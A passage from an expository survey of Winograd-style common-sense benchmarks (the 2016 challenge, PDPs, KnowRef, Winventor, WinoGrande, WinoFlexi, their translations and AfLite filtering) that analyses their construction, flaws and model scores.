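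The contest took place in New York in July 2016, at IJCAI, a large AI conference. The *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules* offered $25,000 to the first team to score 90% in both rounds, and $500 to $1,000 to each of the top three programs that scored over 65% in the first round. Four teams entered a total of six programs. In *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz reported two sets of results because unexpected punctuation in the input file had affected a handful of questions for one team.

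| Entrant | Correct out of 60 | With corrected input |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dhondt, independent | 27 (45%) | |
| Denis Robert, independent | 19 (32%) | |
| Nicos Isaak, Open University of Cyprus | 29 (48%) | |
| Quan Liu, University of Science and Technology of China, program 1 | 28 (47%) | 29 (48%) |
| Quan Liu, program 2 | 29 (48%) | 35 (58%) |
| Quan Liu, program 3 | 27 (45%) | 35 (58%) |

The best program's score is usually given as 58%, which is the corrected figure. On the original input, no program scored above 48%. No program qualified for the second round, so the organisers did not hold it, and nobody won a prize.

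Even 58% is weak evidence of common sense. A program that guessed would average about 27 correct answers out of 60, with a standard deviation of nearly 4. It would get 35 (58%) or more about once in 40 attempts, and the best of six guessing programs would do so in about one contest in seven. The worst entry also scored as far below 27 as the best scored above it. Kocijan and colleagues say most of the others scored low because they relied mainly on stored knowledge, and their makers had given them only the facts needed for the published examples, which were no use on new questions.

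Liu's team used a different method, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues later developed further in *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (2016). They represented each word as a list of numbers learned from Wikipedia, so that words used in similar contexts got similar numbers. They then adjusted the numbers using databases of everyday facts, for example that winning makes people happy. To resolve a pronoun, the program compared the words around it with the words around each candidate. The best version solved 66.7% of the contest problems, compared with 53.3% without the databases.

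Liu and colleagues attributed this gain to commonsense knowledge. It amounts to eight questions, and 66.7% is the highest of 30 results they reported on the same 60 questions, so the score would probably have been lower on a new set of problems. However, the databases improved the score in every comparison, which suggests that the knowledge helped a little.

The first round was meant to spare the organisers from writing new schemas every year, but they ran the contest only once, in 2016, although they had announced another for 2018. According to Commonsense Reasoning, Nuance stopped sponsoring the competition and the prize is no longer available.

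### Natural text without twins

The organisers claimed that PDPs would test a program on real text and be about as difficult as Winograd schemas. The text is only partly real, because the organisers altered many of the passages. Some of the changes created the ambiguity that a program has to resolve, because the gender or number of the original pronoun had revealed the answer. Porada and Cheung still count PDP among their datasets of attested text, meaning text that nobody wrote for research. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that they had selected or contrived the problems to emphasise certain mental abilities, and that the problems do not represent pronoun resolution in general.

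Like Winograd schemas, PDPs leave out pronouns whose antecedent is only implied. Davis and Pan noted that their corpus also has no pronouns that refer to a whole clause. Davis (2022) argues in *Pragmatic constraints and pronoun reference disambiguation* that the need for background knowledge becomes "much more acute" when the text only implies what a pronoun refers to. The qualifying round therefore excluded some of the hardest pronouns in real books.

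The claim about difficulty holds up better for people than for programs. In the human trial, readers averaged 90.9% on the PDPs and 92% and 93% on two sets of schema sentences. But Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, wrote in their 2020 review that PDPs "were expected to be easier" than schemas. They report that the Liu team's contest method got 58.3% on the PDPs, 13 points above guessing, and 52.8% on the 273 sentences of the Winograd collection, about 3 points above guessing. With only 60 PDPs, the difference between those margins is suggestive at best.

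PDPs might be easier for programs because they have no twins, so a rule based only on sentence structure can succeed. In one of the organisers' examples, from Vera Brittain's *Testament of Youth*, an English tutor invites Marjorie and the narrator "into her room". Morgenstern and colleagues explained that readers know whose room it is because people invite guests into their own rooms. But the tutor is the subject of the sentence, so a program could get the answer by always choosing the most recent named subject. The same rule gives the right answer for Mrs. March and for Mama. It fails on a passage in which Mariano lies stunned while Castello kneels beside him and raises "his head", because it would choose Castello.

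Word association can also help. In the Babar passage among the samples, Babar wonders how to get new clothing, and a rich old man understands that "he is longing for a fine suit". IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*, a 2016 article that includes an interview with Ortiz, points out that a program might resolve this "he" by finding that "suit" and "clothing" are related. The article describes the next pronoun, in "he likes to make people happy", as harder. This "he" is the old man, and the reader has to understand that gifts make people happy and that a rich man can afford them.

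Davis and Pan measured how much one grammatical rule helps. When the pronoun is the subject or object of a verb, the rule picks the most recent noun phrase that has the same grammatical role and agrees in gender and number. The rule was very reliable on the sentences they had collected, so they removed most of the texts to which it applied. In the finished corpus, it is right 45 times and wrong 16 times. A program that used the rule on those 61 problems and guessed on the rest would score about 4 points higher than one that guessed throughout, which Davis and Pan called a "perceptible edge" but "not an enormous edge". They supposed that other such rules existed, but did not notice any common and reliable enough to use for pruning.

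The organisers checked the contest problems for structural clues too, and some evidence suggests they removed the obvious ones. When Liu and colleagues ran standard pronoun-resolution programs on the 60 problems, the results were close to guessing. Those programs relied on traditional clues such as gender and context, so the problems may still contain subtler patterns that a language model could learn from a large amount of text.

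Two of the published samples do allow the same check as twins. In both, a boy whips a pony until it throws him, and John laughs. He says "Served him right" in one version, where "him" is the boy, and "Good for him" in the other, where "him" is the pony.

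## KnowRef: web sentences with the names replaced

Davis and Pan sometimes changed a character's gender by hand so that a pronoun would have two possible antecedents. For KnowRef, a program made the same kind of change to thousands of sentences from the web. Emami, Trichelair and colleagues built the set at McGill University and Microsoft Research Montreal, and describe the process in *The KNOWREF Coreference Corpus* (2018). The paper is usually dated 2019, when they presented it at a conference.

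Emami and colleagues wanted a test that was both difficult and natural. Programs could do well on standard collections such as OntoNotes by checking gender and number, since few of the pronouns there needed anything more. The Winograd schemas ruled out that method, but there were only 273 sentences, all handwritten. The GAP set, published in 2018, has 4,454 ambiguous pronouns from Wikipedia, but a simple rule based mostly on sentence structure scored about 71 out of 100 on it. Emami and colleagues claim that KnowRef's sentences come from natural text and take "a significant degree of common sense and world knowledge" to resolve.

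### From 100 million sentences to 8,724

The sentences came from the 2018 English Wikipedia, Reddit comments written between 2006 and 2018, and OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. Together these sources supplied about 100 million sentences. A program kept a sentence only if it met four conditions:

1. It has between 9 and 33 words, starts with a capital letter and contains no mathematics.
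2. It has a single connective, such as "but", "because" or a semicolon, with a pronoun after it and none before it. A pronoun before the connective often means that the sentence depends on earlier text.
3. Exactly two noun phrases come before the connective, and neither appears again after it. If one did, the pronoun would probably refer to the other.
4. Both noun phrases refer to people.

About 100,000 sentences met the first three conditions. Emami and colleagues added the fourth because they wanted to study gender cues, and because a program can replace one person's name with another without losing information.

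These conditions make the sentences less varied than the text they came from. Every pronoun in the set is a form of "he" (52.7%) or "she" (47.3%), so there are no questions about objects, such as a trophy and a suitcase, or groups, such as councillors and demonstrators. Each sentence also stands alone, whereas a PDP passage can include several sentences of background.

### Two ways to find the answer

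Emami and colleagues needed an answer for each sentence, and they used different methods for the training and test sets.

The training sentences came from Reddit. About 70,000 passed the filters, and in about 7,500 of those the two people had names of different genders, according to a list of 40,000 names. A program could use gender to work out the answers in these sentences. If a sentence mentions James and Jessica and then "she", the program records Jessica as the answer. It then changes James to Jane so that gender no longer reveals the answer.

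One published example originally read "Warren tries to apologize to Rose, but she refuses to accept". KnowRef changes "Warren" to "Wanda". Sometimes it changes the pronouns too. In another example, Tom arrives where Vanessa was tied up, but "she has come free of her lead". KnowRef changes "Vanessa" to "Alex", "she" to "he" and "her" to "his".

This method needs no human labelling, but some of its answers are wrong. One annotator checked 100 of the training sentences and judged that 86 had the correct answer, 11 had the wrong one, and three had no clear answer. At that rate, about 800 of the 7,455 training sentences would have a wrong answer, and about 200 more would have no clear answer.

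For the test set, Emami and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia and OpenSubtitles instead, so that a program could not benefit from habits of style it had learned from Reddit. They again replaced names to remove the gender cue, but this time people chose the answers. Six annotators read 2,000 of the roughly 10,000 candidate sentences and, for each one, chose a name or marked it "neither" or "unclear". The researchers kept the 1,269 sentences on which at least five annotators chose the same name.

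The KnowRef paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 for the test set. This statistic measures agreement among several people, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The selection guarantees a fairly high value, because a sentence needed five matching votes from the six annotators to enter the test set. A kappa of 0.78 is roughly what would result if all six agreed on two-thirds of the sentences and one dissented on each of the rest.

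### What the original writer could rely on

Replacing names can produce ambiguous sentences that people would be unlikely to write. Someone writing about a man and a woman can use "she" without checking that the rest of the sentence makes clear who she is. In the invented sentence "Daniel met Laura for lunch, but she had already eaten", "she" is clearly Laura. If Daniel becomes Diana, either woman could have already eaten, but KnowRef's program would still record Laura as the correct answer. A person writing about two women would probably have noticed the problem and repeated the name.

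This may explain some of the 11 wrong answers in the check. The annotator judged the edited sentences, so a recorded answer could match what the Reddit user meant but seem wrong because the edit had hidden that one of the people was a man. A model trained on such a sentence learns to give an answer that the text does not support.

The test set is better protected against sentences that have become ambiguous, because they are unlikely to get five matching votes out of six. But agreement among readers does not show that they needed much knowledge. Emami and colleagues explain the Wanda and Rose example by pointing out that people accept apologies, so the person who refuses must be Rose. A program could also learn from a large amount of text that the person who accepts or refuses is usually the one who receives the apology. Random names prevent a program from linking "Rose" with "accept", but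 it can still link a position in the sentence with "accept".

The twin in a Winograd schema makes it harder to succeed with such a pattern. The apology sentence could have a twin that ends "but she can't find the words", where "she" is Wanda. KnowRef has no twins, but the first name is correct in 50.7% of its sentences and the second in 49.2%, so a program that always picks the same position gets about half of them right. Patterns that combine a verb, a connective and a position could do better.

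### Consistency and antecedent switching

KnowRef has no twins, but its sentences can be paired by swapping the two names wherever they appear, a method called antecedent switching. For example, "Alex tells Paulo, but he does not believe him" becomes "Paulo tells Alex, but he does not believe him", and the correct answer changes from Paulo to Alex. Consistency is the share of a model's answers that change, as they should, when the names are swapped.

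The idea of swapping the two candidates came from earlier work on the Winograd collection, where the swap made sense for 131 of the 273 sentences, according to a 2020 review by Kocijan and colleagues. Bob and Carl can be swapped in a sentence where Bob collapses on the sidewalk and Carl comes to help, but if a trophy does not fit in a suitcase, swapping the two makes no sense. In KnowRef both candidates are always people, so nearly every sentence still makes sense after a swap.

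Low consistency means that a model's answers depend on the names themselves. The clearest case in Emami and colleagues' tests was a rule-based program from Stanford, with 0% consistency. It relied mostly on a dictionary that scored words by how often they appeared as masculine or feminine, so it chose the same name regardless of its position in the sentence.

High consistency is weaker evidence. A program that always chose the first person mentioned would be perfectly consistent, because its answer would change with every swap, but it would be right only about half the time. A model can also be consistently wrong. In the test sentence "Peter had not realised how old Henry was until he sees his daughter", "he" is Peter, but BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, chose Henry. After the names were swapped, it chose Peter, which was also wrong but counts as consistent.

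Real names can also affect a model's answers. BERT correctly chose Poulidor as "he" in "Poulidor was no match for Merckx, although he offered much resistance", but it still chose Poulidor when the names were swapped and the correct answer was Merckx. Raymond Poulidor and Eddy Merckx were famous racing cyclists, so a model may have learned about them from other text. Davis renamed Medvedev and Putin for a similar reason.

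### The 2019 results

Emami and colleagues first tested six native English speakers on 100 of the test questions, and the speakers scored 92%. This is a reasonable benchmark for the programs, but other readers had already agreed on the answers to these questions.

They then tested five existing pronoun-resolution programs, which sort all the phrases in a text into groups that refer to the same thing rather than choosing between two names. Sometimes a program puts the pronoun in a group with neither candidate. The researchers left such sentences out when they calculated accuracy, which made some programs look better than they were.

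They also trained BERT for the task. For each sentence they made two copies, replacing the pronoun with one name in the first copy and with the other name in the second. BERT turned each copy into a list of 768 numbers, written *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the training adjusted a list of weights, *v*. The probability of the first name was then

*P*₁ = exp(*v*·*h*₁) / (exp(*v*·*h*₁) + exp(*v*·*h*₂)),

and the probability of the second was 1 − *P*₁.

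| Program | Correct, out of all sentences | Correct, out of sentences answered | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, rule-based | 45% | 52% | 0% |
| Stanford, statistical | 45% | 50% | 76% |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 45% | 49% | 66% |
| Latent tree model | 47% | 54% | 78% |
| End-to-end neural network | 35% | 60% | 62% |
| The same network, trained on OntoNotes and KnowRef | 52% | 65% | 67% |
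| BERT, trained on KnowRef | 61% | 61% | 69% |
| BERT, trained on KnowRef with switched copies | 71% | 71% | 89% |

Most of the older programs were close to chance. The end-to-end network appears to do better, at 60%, but it gave no usable answer for more than 40% of the sentences. After training on KnowRef as well as OntoNotes, it reached 65%, above BERT's 61%, but BERT answered every question and got more right.

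These programs' low scores show that they depended on cues that KnowRef had removed, but not that the remaining cues amount to common sense. Emami and colleagues suggest that OntoNotes contains too few pronouns of this type for a program to learn to resolve them.

Adding a switched copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training set to nearly 15,000, raised BERT's accuracy by 10 points and its consistency by 20 (last row of the table). The two gains are related because consistency limits accuracy. If a program gives the same name for both versions of a sentence, it is right on exactly one of them, because the correct answers are opposite. If it changes its answer, it is right on both or wrong on both. A program with a consistency of *c* can therefore have an accuracy of at most (1 + *c*)/2 over both versions.

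The same reasoning gives an estimate of what the extra training changed. If BERT did as well on the swapped sentences as on the originals, then before the extra training it would have been right on both versions of about 46% of the sentences, right on one version of 31%, and wrong on both versions of about 23%. Afterwards the shares would have been about 66%, 11% and 23%. On this assumption, BERT learned from the switched copies to ignore the names in cases where it had been inconsistent, but the share of sentences it got wrong both times did not fall.

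Antecedent switching gave a smaller benefit on GAP, where it raised BERT's score from 69.2 to 71.1. It also removed a slight difference between the scores for female and male pronouns. Switching names takes little work, and it remains a useful check on whether a model relies on names.

Later models have done much better on KnowRef without any training on it. *WinoGrande* reports 84.2% for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, after training on Rahman and Ng's student-written pairs, and 85.6% after training on WinoGrande. But both BERT and RoBERTa had already been trained on Wikipedia, where the original sentences still have names that reveal the answer.

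### KnowRef-60K

This overlap was one reason for a second, larger set. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, found that almost every KnowRef test sentence closely matched a sentence in Wikipedia. They took the sentences for KnowRef-60K only from Reddit comments written between 2006 and 2019, because neither BERT nor RoBERTa was trained on them. The set has 64,301 problems, including 3,061 for testing. Human annotators chose the answers this time, so the answers did not depend on the gender of names.

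The other reason was that Winograd-style sentences had become predictable. Most sentences in the original collection, DPR and WinoGrande have two clauses joined by a word like "because". Sentences from Reddit can be less regular. In one, a user reports that *Forbes* cleared Edison of blame because "his assistant" had agreed to take part in the trials and because people knew little about radiation poisoning at the time. The sentence has several clauses, and much of the detail has little to do with who "his" refers to. Others are shorter, such as one in which Gordon plays baseball better than Joseph, "but no one gives him any credit".

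BERT scored 67.9% on KnowRef-60K and RoBERTa 76.6%. This was each model's lowest score in the comparison, apart from WinoGrande, which was filtered to remove sentences that such models solved easily. On the Winograd collection, BERT scored 71.4% and RoBERTa 91.2%, and on DPR they scored 84.9% and 93.1%.

The gaps exaggerate how much harder KnowRef-60K is. The researchers had trained BERT on other sentences from DPR, which helped it on the DPR test. They had trained RoBERTa on WNLI, a set of Winograd sentences rewritten as true-or-false questions, and Kocijan and colleagues note a major overlap between WNLI's training questions and the original Winograd collection. RoBERTa had therefore been trained on some of the sentences it was tested on. BERT had no such advantage on the Winograd collection, and it scored less than 4 points higher there than on KnowRef-60K. The collection has only 273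 sentences, so that difference could be due to chance.

Porada and Cheung later compared Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model from 2024, with Maverick, a dedicated coreference program trained on OntoNotes. Llama did better on four Winograd-style sets, scoring 82% against 71% on the Winograd collection and 80% against 60% on the part of WinoGrande about people. But on KnowRef-60K, Maverick scored 87% and Llama 73%.

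Porada and Cheung found the same pattern on ordinary text, where Maverick was ahead on all the large sets. They suggest that KnowRef-60K is more like ordinary text than like sentences written for a test. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, calls it a hybrid of the two. People on Reddit follow the usual habits of pronoun use, and these remain after a name is replaced. A program that has learned them from news and conversations could answer many of the questions with little knowledge of the world.

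This supports the claim that KnowRef's sentences are natural, but weakens the claim that they mainly test common sense. Porada and Cheung did not establish why Llama did so badly. They also combined the two systems, using Maverick for people the text mentions often and Llama for the rest. The combination matched or beat both systems on most sets, but scored only 77% on KnowRef-60K, a result they could not explain.

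### Winventor: suggestions for human editors

A program can also draft questions from web text and leave the final decisions to people. Nicos Isaak, who had entered a program in the 2016 contest, took this approach in *Winventor* with his colleague Loizos Michael at the Open University of Cyprus. They wanted to use Winograd schemas as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. This would require a constant supply of new schemas, because a bot could memorise old ones.

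Winventor searches about 88 million sentences from English Wikipedia. It corrects the spelling and grammar, then looks for a pronoun with two possible antecedents. In its strict mode, the candidates must match each other and the pronoun in gender and number. If a sentence has several candidates, the program scores them with rules of thumb, such as favouring noun phrases that start with "the". It then writes a question about the pronoun, such as "Who was under contract at a local inn?", and a person chooses the correct answer.

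The program also tries to write a twin by replacing a word with its closest antonym. Isaak and Michael tested this by giving Winventor one sentence from each of Rahman and Ng's pairs. One pair begins "The cat caught the mouse because it was" and ends in "clever" or "careless". From the "clever" version, Winventor produced a twin ending in "stupid", which works as well as "careless". For a sentence in which Apple defeats Microsoft because "they were creative", it proposed "untalent", which is not an English word.

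Winventor rejected 527 of the 943 sentences, mostly because it could not connect the pronoun to any candidates. It produced questions for the other 416, and for 254 of those it found the same pronoun and two candidates as the students.

The suggestions often need editing. In one Wikipedia sentence, Frederick is distant from his family, Eleanor has a great influence on the education of his children, and "she therefore played an important role" in the rise of the House of Hapsburg. The gender of "she" gives the answer away, so an editor changed Eleanor to John and "she" to "he". KnowRef's program makes the same kind of change, but here a person can check that the new sentence still has a clear answer. It does, because "therefore" links the important role to John's influence on the children.

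Isaak and Michael paid 100 online workers to rate 20 single sentences and 10 full schemas from the strict mode. On average, 69% of the workers judged a single sentence valid, and 73% judged a schema valid. The workers rated the questions instead of answering them, so the study does not show whether they would have agreed on the antecedents. Rating a question as valid is also easier than checking it against the six conditions for a Winograd schema.

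In the last study, ten colleagues with experience of writing schemas wrote as many pronoun problems as they could in 10 minutes. They averaged seven problems without help and 20 when they could use 15 of Winventor's suggestions. The comparison favours Winventor because the colleagues always worked without it first and could reuse finished suggestions in the second round. But the problems also became more varied. The share of complex sentences (those with a main clause and a dependent clause) that expressed cause and effect, usually with "because", fell from 91% without help to 9% with Winventor's suggestions.

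## WinoGrande: sentence pairs written by crowd workers

In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and three colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington returned to invented sentence pairs for WinoGrande, but paid online crowd workers to write them. Language models had by then scored about 90% on versions of the original Winograd collection, and the team doubted that this showed common sense. People who write many test questions tend to repeat patterns without noticing, and a model can learn those patterns. The team wanted a harder and much larger set.

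### What the workers wrote

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small amounts for small tasks, wrote the sentence pairs. Only people with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% could take part. Their instructions followed the rules for Winograd schemas, including the ban on word association, but let the twins differ more. Levesque had allowed a difference of a word or two. WinoGrande's sentences had to be 15 to 30 words long, and twins had to share at least 70% of their words, so twins of 20 words could differ in as many as six.

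The workers wrote social pairs, about two people of the same gender with contrasting qualities, feelings or roles, and physical pairs, about two objects with contrasting properties, uses or locations. In one social pair, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school". The twin sentence has "more" instead of "less", which changes the answer from Robert to Samuel. Stating the contrast outright makes a pair much easier to write, because the worker can then change the answer by replacing a word like "less" with its opposite.

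Before writing, each worker received a random article from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and picked a word from it that both twins had to contain. This anchor word could not be a grammatical word such as "the" or "he", and it did not have to be the special word. Sakaguchi and colleagues expected that workers inventing twins from scratch would reuse the same words and sentence patterns. They drew on a psychological theory that suitable constraints make people more creative, and report that the anchor words greatly increased the range of topics in their pilot studies.

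The released sentences contain 16,469 different words, compared with 919 in the 273 sentences of the Winograd collection, but this mostly reflects the size of the set. KnowRef's 1,269 test sentences, which come from the web, contain 5,310 different words. WinoGrande has about 35 times as many sentences as that test set but only three times as many different words. Vocabulary grows more slowly than the amount of text, and some of KnowRef's words are probably unusual names. Even so, the comparison suggests that the workers' sentences were less varied than ordinary writing, despite the random topics.

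### Checking by other workers

Three other workers checked each sentence. It passed if it met three conditions:

1. Most of the three workers chose the intended answer.
2. They agreed that one candidate was clearly more plausible than the other.
3. Word association with the text right around the pronoun did not give the answer away, as it does with the race car and the school bus.

The writers produced about 77,000 sentences, or 38,000 pairs. About 53,000 sentences (68%) passed, and the researchers discarded the rest.

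The first condition is weak on its own. If a sentence is so ambiguous that readers split evenly, at least two out of three will still choose the intended answer half the time. KnowRef required five matching votes out of six. The second condition should catch ambiguous sentences, but only if the workers notice a second possible reading.

Based on the stated pay, writing and checking the sentences cost roughly $22,000, not counting Amazon's fees or the pilot studies. Writers earned 40 cents a pair, which comes to about $15,000 for all the pairs. Checkers earned three cents a sentence, so checking 77,000 sentences three times each cost about $7,000. The total is about 42 cents for each sentence that passed. At his rate of about three schemas an hour, Davis would have needed an estimated 8,800 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, to write as many pairs as passed, assuming he kept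 having new ideas.

The low pay probably affected the quality of the sentences. Davis took 20 minutes to write a pair, and a worker at that pace would have earned $1.20 an hour. To earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a worker had to finish a pair about every three minutes.

### A blank instead of a pronoun

WinoGrande's questions have a blank where the pronoun would be. In one, a door makes more noise than a window when it opens, "because the _ had less grease on its hinges". The candidates are the door and the window, and the answer is the door. Sakaguchi and colleagues borrowed this format from earlier work on the Winograd collection and maintain that it does not make the questions easier for a model.

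However, replacing the pronoun with a blank changes the task. Porada notes that WinoGrande is a fill-in-the-blank test, although people often present it as pronoun resolution, as its makers did. With a blank, writers don't have to work around the habits of pronoun use that made schemas slow to write. Readers will not take "it" to be the suitcase in the sentence about the awkwardly shaped trophy, but if "the _" replaces "it", they can easily fill in "suitcase".

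Some WinoGrande questions would not work with a pronoun in place of the blank. One begins "So _ was sorry because Christine's cat was bitten by Jessica's dog". If it began "So she was sorry", readers would look for a woman mentioned earlier. A blank also makes it obvious that there is something to work out, whereas Levesque and his colleagues had hoped for sentences whose ambiguity people would not notice.

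Sakaguchi and colleagues say that WinoGrande tests social and physical common sense, and that its questions are trivial for people but hard for systems that rely on patterns in words. To check that people find the questions easy, they asked three workers to answer each one, and the majority answer was right 94% of the time. Whether the questions are hard for those systems depends on how well the writers avoided giving answers away and how well the researchers caught the cases where they had. After the workers' checks, the researchers also used an algorithm to remove sentences whose answers a simple classifier could predict.

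### Flawed questions

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that many sentences in the filtered set are not Winograd schemas. In one example, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them "had terrible nerves recently". They point out that "nerves" is more strongly associated with "anxiety" than with "bipolar" in a Google search, so a program can choose Robert without understanding the sentence.

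The workers' third check could easily miss this kind of association. The text around the blank is only about somebody having terrible nerves, and neither name has anything to do with nerves. The clue is in the first sentence, where "anxiety" appears next to "Robert". Levesque and his colleagues recommended personal names as a protection against association, but they don't help if the sentence links a revealing word to each name.

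In another of their examples, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables, or the tablecloths, "were square", though the sentence already describes the tablecloths as square. Kocijan and colleagues found other sentences hard to understand, such as one in which George chooses knives over guns for a duel because one of the weapons "could partially injure them".

The test set also contains a pair about someone who spills water and jello on a remote control. In one sentence the blank is probably the reason the remote is sticky, and in the other it is probably not the reason. A reader only needs to know that jello is sticky and notice the word "not".

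Kocijan and colleagues did not count the flawed sentences. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, counted a different kind of flaw. While translating the 1,767 test questions, they found 89 (5%) that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Four open models averaged 56.5% on these 89 in English, not far above guessing, compared with 81.3% on most of the other questions. After the translators repaired the 89 questions, the models did almost as well on them in Estonian as on the rest.

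If even the best system can only guess on the flawed questions, it loses about 2.5 points. This hardly matters for a model that scores 60%, but it matters for one that scores close to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7% on the English questions, so it got about 94 wrong. If it could only guess on the 89 flawed questions, they would account for nearly half of its errors.

The 5% figure depends on two translators' judgement, and people disagree about which questions are ambiguous. Two other team members answered the repaired Estonian questions and marked any they found undecidable. One marked 22 and the other 106, with only eight in common.

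### WinoFlexi

Nicos Isaak and Loizos Michael, who also made Winventor, tried crowd workers at about the same time as Sakaguchi's team. *WinoFlexi* (Isaak and Michael, 2019) describes a website where workers wrote complete schemas for a dollar each, with bonuses for good ones. Workers chose their own topics, but they had to practise on questions from the Winograd collection before they could write. The site later gave them occasional test questions and banned anyone whose score fell too low. An evaluator approved or rejected each schema. At first the site's administrator was the only evaluator, but workers who did well could qualify as evaluators too.

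In a week, 50 workers produced 165 schemas, of which Isaak and Michael counted 135 as valid. The total cost was $258, or $1.91 per valid schema. In one of the better schemas, Erica phones Jennifer because "she was not responding to email" in one version and because "she was not able to email" in the other.

Kocijan and colleagues repeated the figure of 135 in their 2020 review. For their later paper, they checked the schemas and found only 84 distinct valid ones, about half of the total. By that count, each valid schema cost about $3. They noted that nobody had told the workers to avoid sentences that word association could solve. In one schema, a martial artist defends himself from a drug dealer because "he was violent", and the word "violent" alone suggests the drug dealer.

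Isaak and Michael also found a mistake in a schema about Karen, who loves going to salons to get her nails done. The question is whether the salons or the nails looked nicely "decorated" in one version and "manicured" in the other. The "manicured" version breaks the rule on selectional restrictions, because only the nails can be manicured. Isaak and Michael concluded that a schema might need more than one evaluator.

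They also argued that the schemas were as good as those in the Winograd collection, because three existing programs performed similarly on both. But two of the three were right about as often as they were wrong on both sets, and a program that mostly guesses will score about the same on good schemas and bad ones.

WinoGrande's 68% pass rate is based on workers' judgements, and specialists would probably have passed fewer. On WinoFlexi, the site's own evaluators were much more lenient than specialists who knew the six conditions.

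### Other languages and grammatical gender

Researchers have translated both WinoGrande and the original collection into many languages, but grammatical gender can reveal the answer in translation. In English, "it" can refer to either a trophy or a suitcase. In German, "it" becomes *sie* for the trophy (*Trophäe*, feminine) and *er* for the suitcase (*Koffer*, masculine). A German reader who sees "weil er zu klein ist" ("because it is too small") knows from *er* alone that the suitcase is too small, so the sentence no longer tests common sense.

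The same property makes the English sentence a good test of translation, because a program has to work out what "it" refers to before choosing between *er* and *sie*. Winograd's 1971 question about French relied on this, and Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, proposed using schemas to test translation programs.

*Wino-X* (Emelin and Sennrich, 2021) built such a test from WinoGrande's 9,630 physical pairs. Emelin and Sennrich replaced the blank with "it" and used Google Translate to make two translations of each sentence, differing mainly in the gender of the pronoun. They dropped sentences that did not work with "it", such as those with plural nouns. They also dropped sentences whose two candidates had the same gender in the target language, because the pronoun would then be the same in both translations. This left 3,774 sentences for German, 2,988 for French and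 2,238 for Russian.

Bilingual raters who tried 100 sentences per language chose the correct translation 84% to 88% of the time. Emelin and Sennrich tested three translation systems for each language by checking which of the two translations each system gave a higher probability. All scored between 49.6% and 51.1%, which is no better than guessing. Most relied heavily on the gender of the pronoun. The Russian system that Emelin and Sennrich trained themselves gave the masculine pronoun a higher probability in about 79% of sentences, although that pronoun was correct in only about 40%. These systems date from 2021 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

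Emelin and Sennrich also made a version for testing language models, which keeps the blank. In French and Russian, adjectives and verbs can take different endings depending on the subject's gender, so an ending can reveal or rule out the correct answer when the candidates differ in gender. In one French sentence, a bartender pours juice from a blender into a glass until the blank is *plein* ("full"). *Plein* is masculine, as are both *verre* (glass) and *mixeur* (blender), so it fits either candidate. If the bartender were filling a *tasse* (cup), which is feminine, *plein* would rule out the correct answer and *pleine* would reveal it. For French and Russian, they therefore kept only sentences whose candidates share a gender. This left 2,792 sentences in French and 1,486 in Russian, compared with 5,834 in German, where adjectives in this position do not change.

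Estonian has no grammatical gender, but number can also give away the answer. In one WinoGrande question, a girl eats fewer beans than meat because the blank "made her full". The English "made" fits both candidates, but the Estonian verb *tegi* is singular, so it fits only the meat, which is the right answer. Ojastu and colleagues found this mistake in a machine translation. Their human translators removed the clue by rewriting the sentence as "she became full from the _". The translators also had to deal with Estonian's 14 grammatical cases, because each candidate needs a form that fits the blank and is the same in both twins.

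Translation quality clearly affected scores. Five commercial models averaged 88.2% on the English test set and 87.8% on the human Estonian translation, but only 81.4% on a translation that an OpenAI model had made from a short prompt. A translator found that this version had changed the meaning of 246 of the 1,617 sentences she compared. A longer, more detailed prompt reduced the number to 191, but the average score was still only 81.1%. Someone who saw only the machine-translated results might wrongly conclude that the models reason much worse in Estonian.

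Common knowledge also varies from place to place. In *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2024) paid translators to put 3,674 WinoGrande questions into eight African languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Shona. Two evaluators for each language judged whether a typical speaker might find each sentence strange, incoherent or disrespectful. A sentence counted as culturally appropriate only if both evaluators called it typical, and 20.6% of the translated questions were translated acceptably but failed this test. In one question, Jessica thinks that "Sandstorm" is the greatest song ever written, Patricia hates it, and one of them buys a ticket to a jazz concert. The reader has to know that "Sandstorm" is not jazz. OpenAI's models did about 3% better on the culturally appropriate questions.

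The Estonian team adapted 53 questions to local conditions. For example, it changed a question about whether someone in a city or a desert would often see a cactus in the yard to one about a juniper on the mainland or an island.

Ojastu and colleagues list 12 translations of WinoGrande. People translated four of them and corrected machine translations for another four. One of the corrected translations is in Kyrgyz, and *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (2026) includes a Kyrgyz translation made in a supervised university course. The remaining four translations, in Italian, Romanian, Lithuanian and Egyptian Arabic, are uncorrected machine translations. All four languages have grammatical gender, so a model can probably answer some of the questions from the ending of a verb or an adjective, unless the makers filtered the sentences as Emelin and Sennrich did.

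## AfLite: removing the items a simple classifier can predict

Workers checked WinoGrande's sentences one at a time, but some flaws show up only when many sentences share them. In one pair from *WinoGrande*, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" was very weak in one sentence and very strong in the other. Readers easily choose William for "weak" and Jason for "strong", and neither sentence looks faulty.

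However, a program could get both answers by matching favourable words with each other, without using any knowledge of climbing. It would match Jason, whose walls are "advanced", with "strong", and William with "weak". The same rule works for a sentence about a monkey who loved to play with some balls but ignored some blocks because he found them exciting (or dull).

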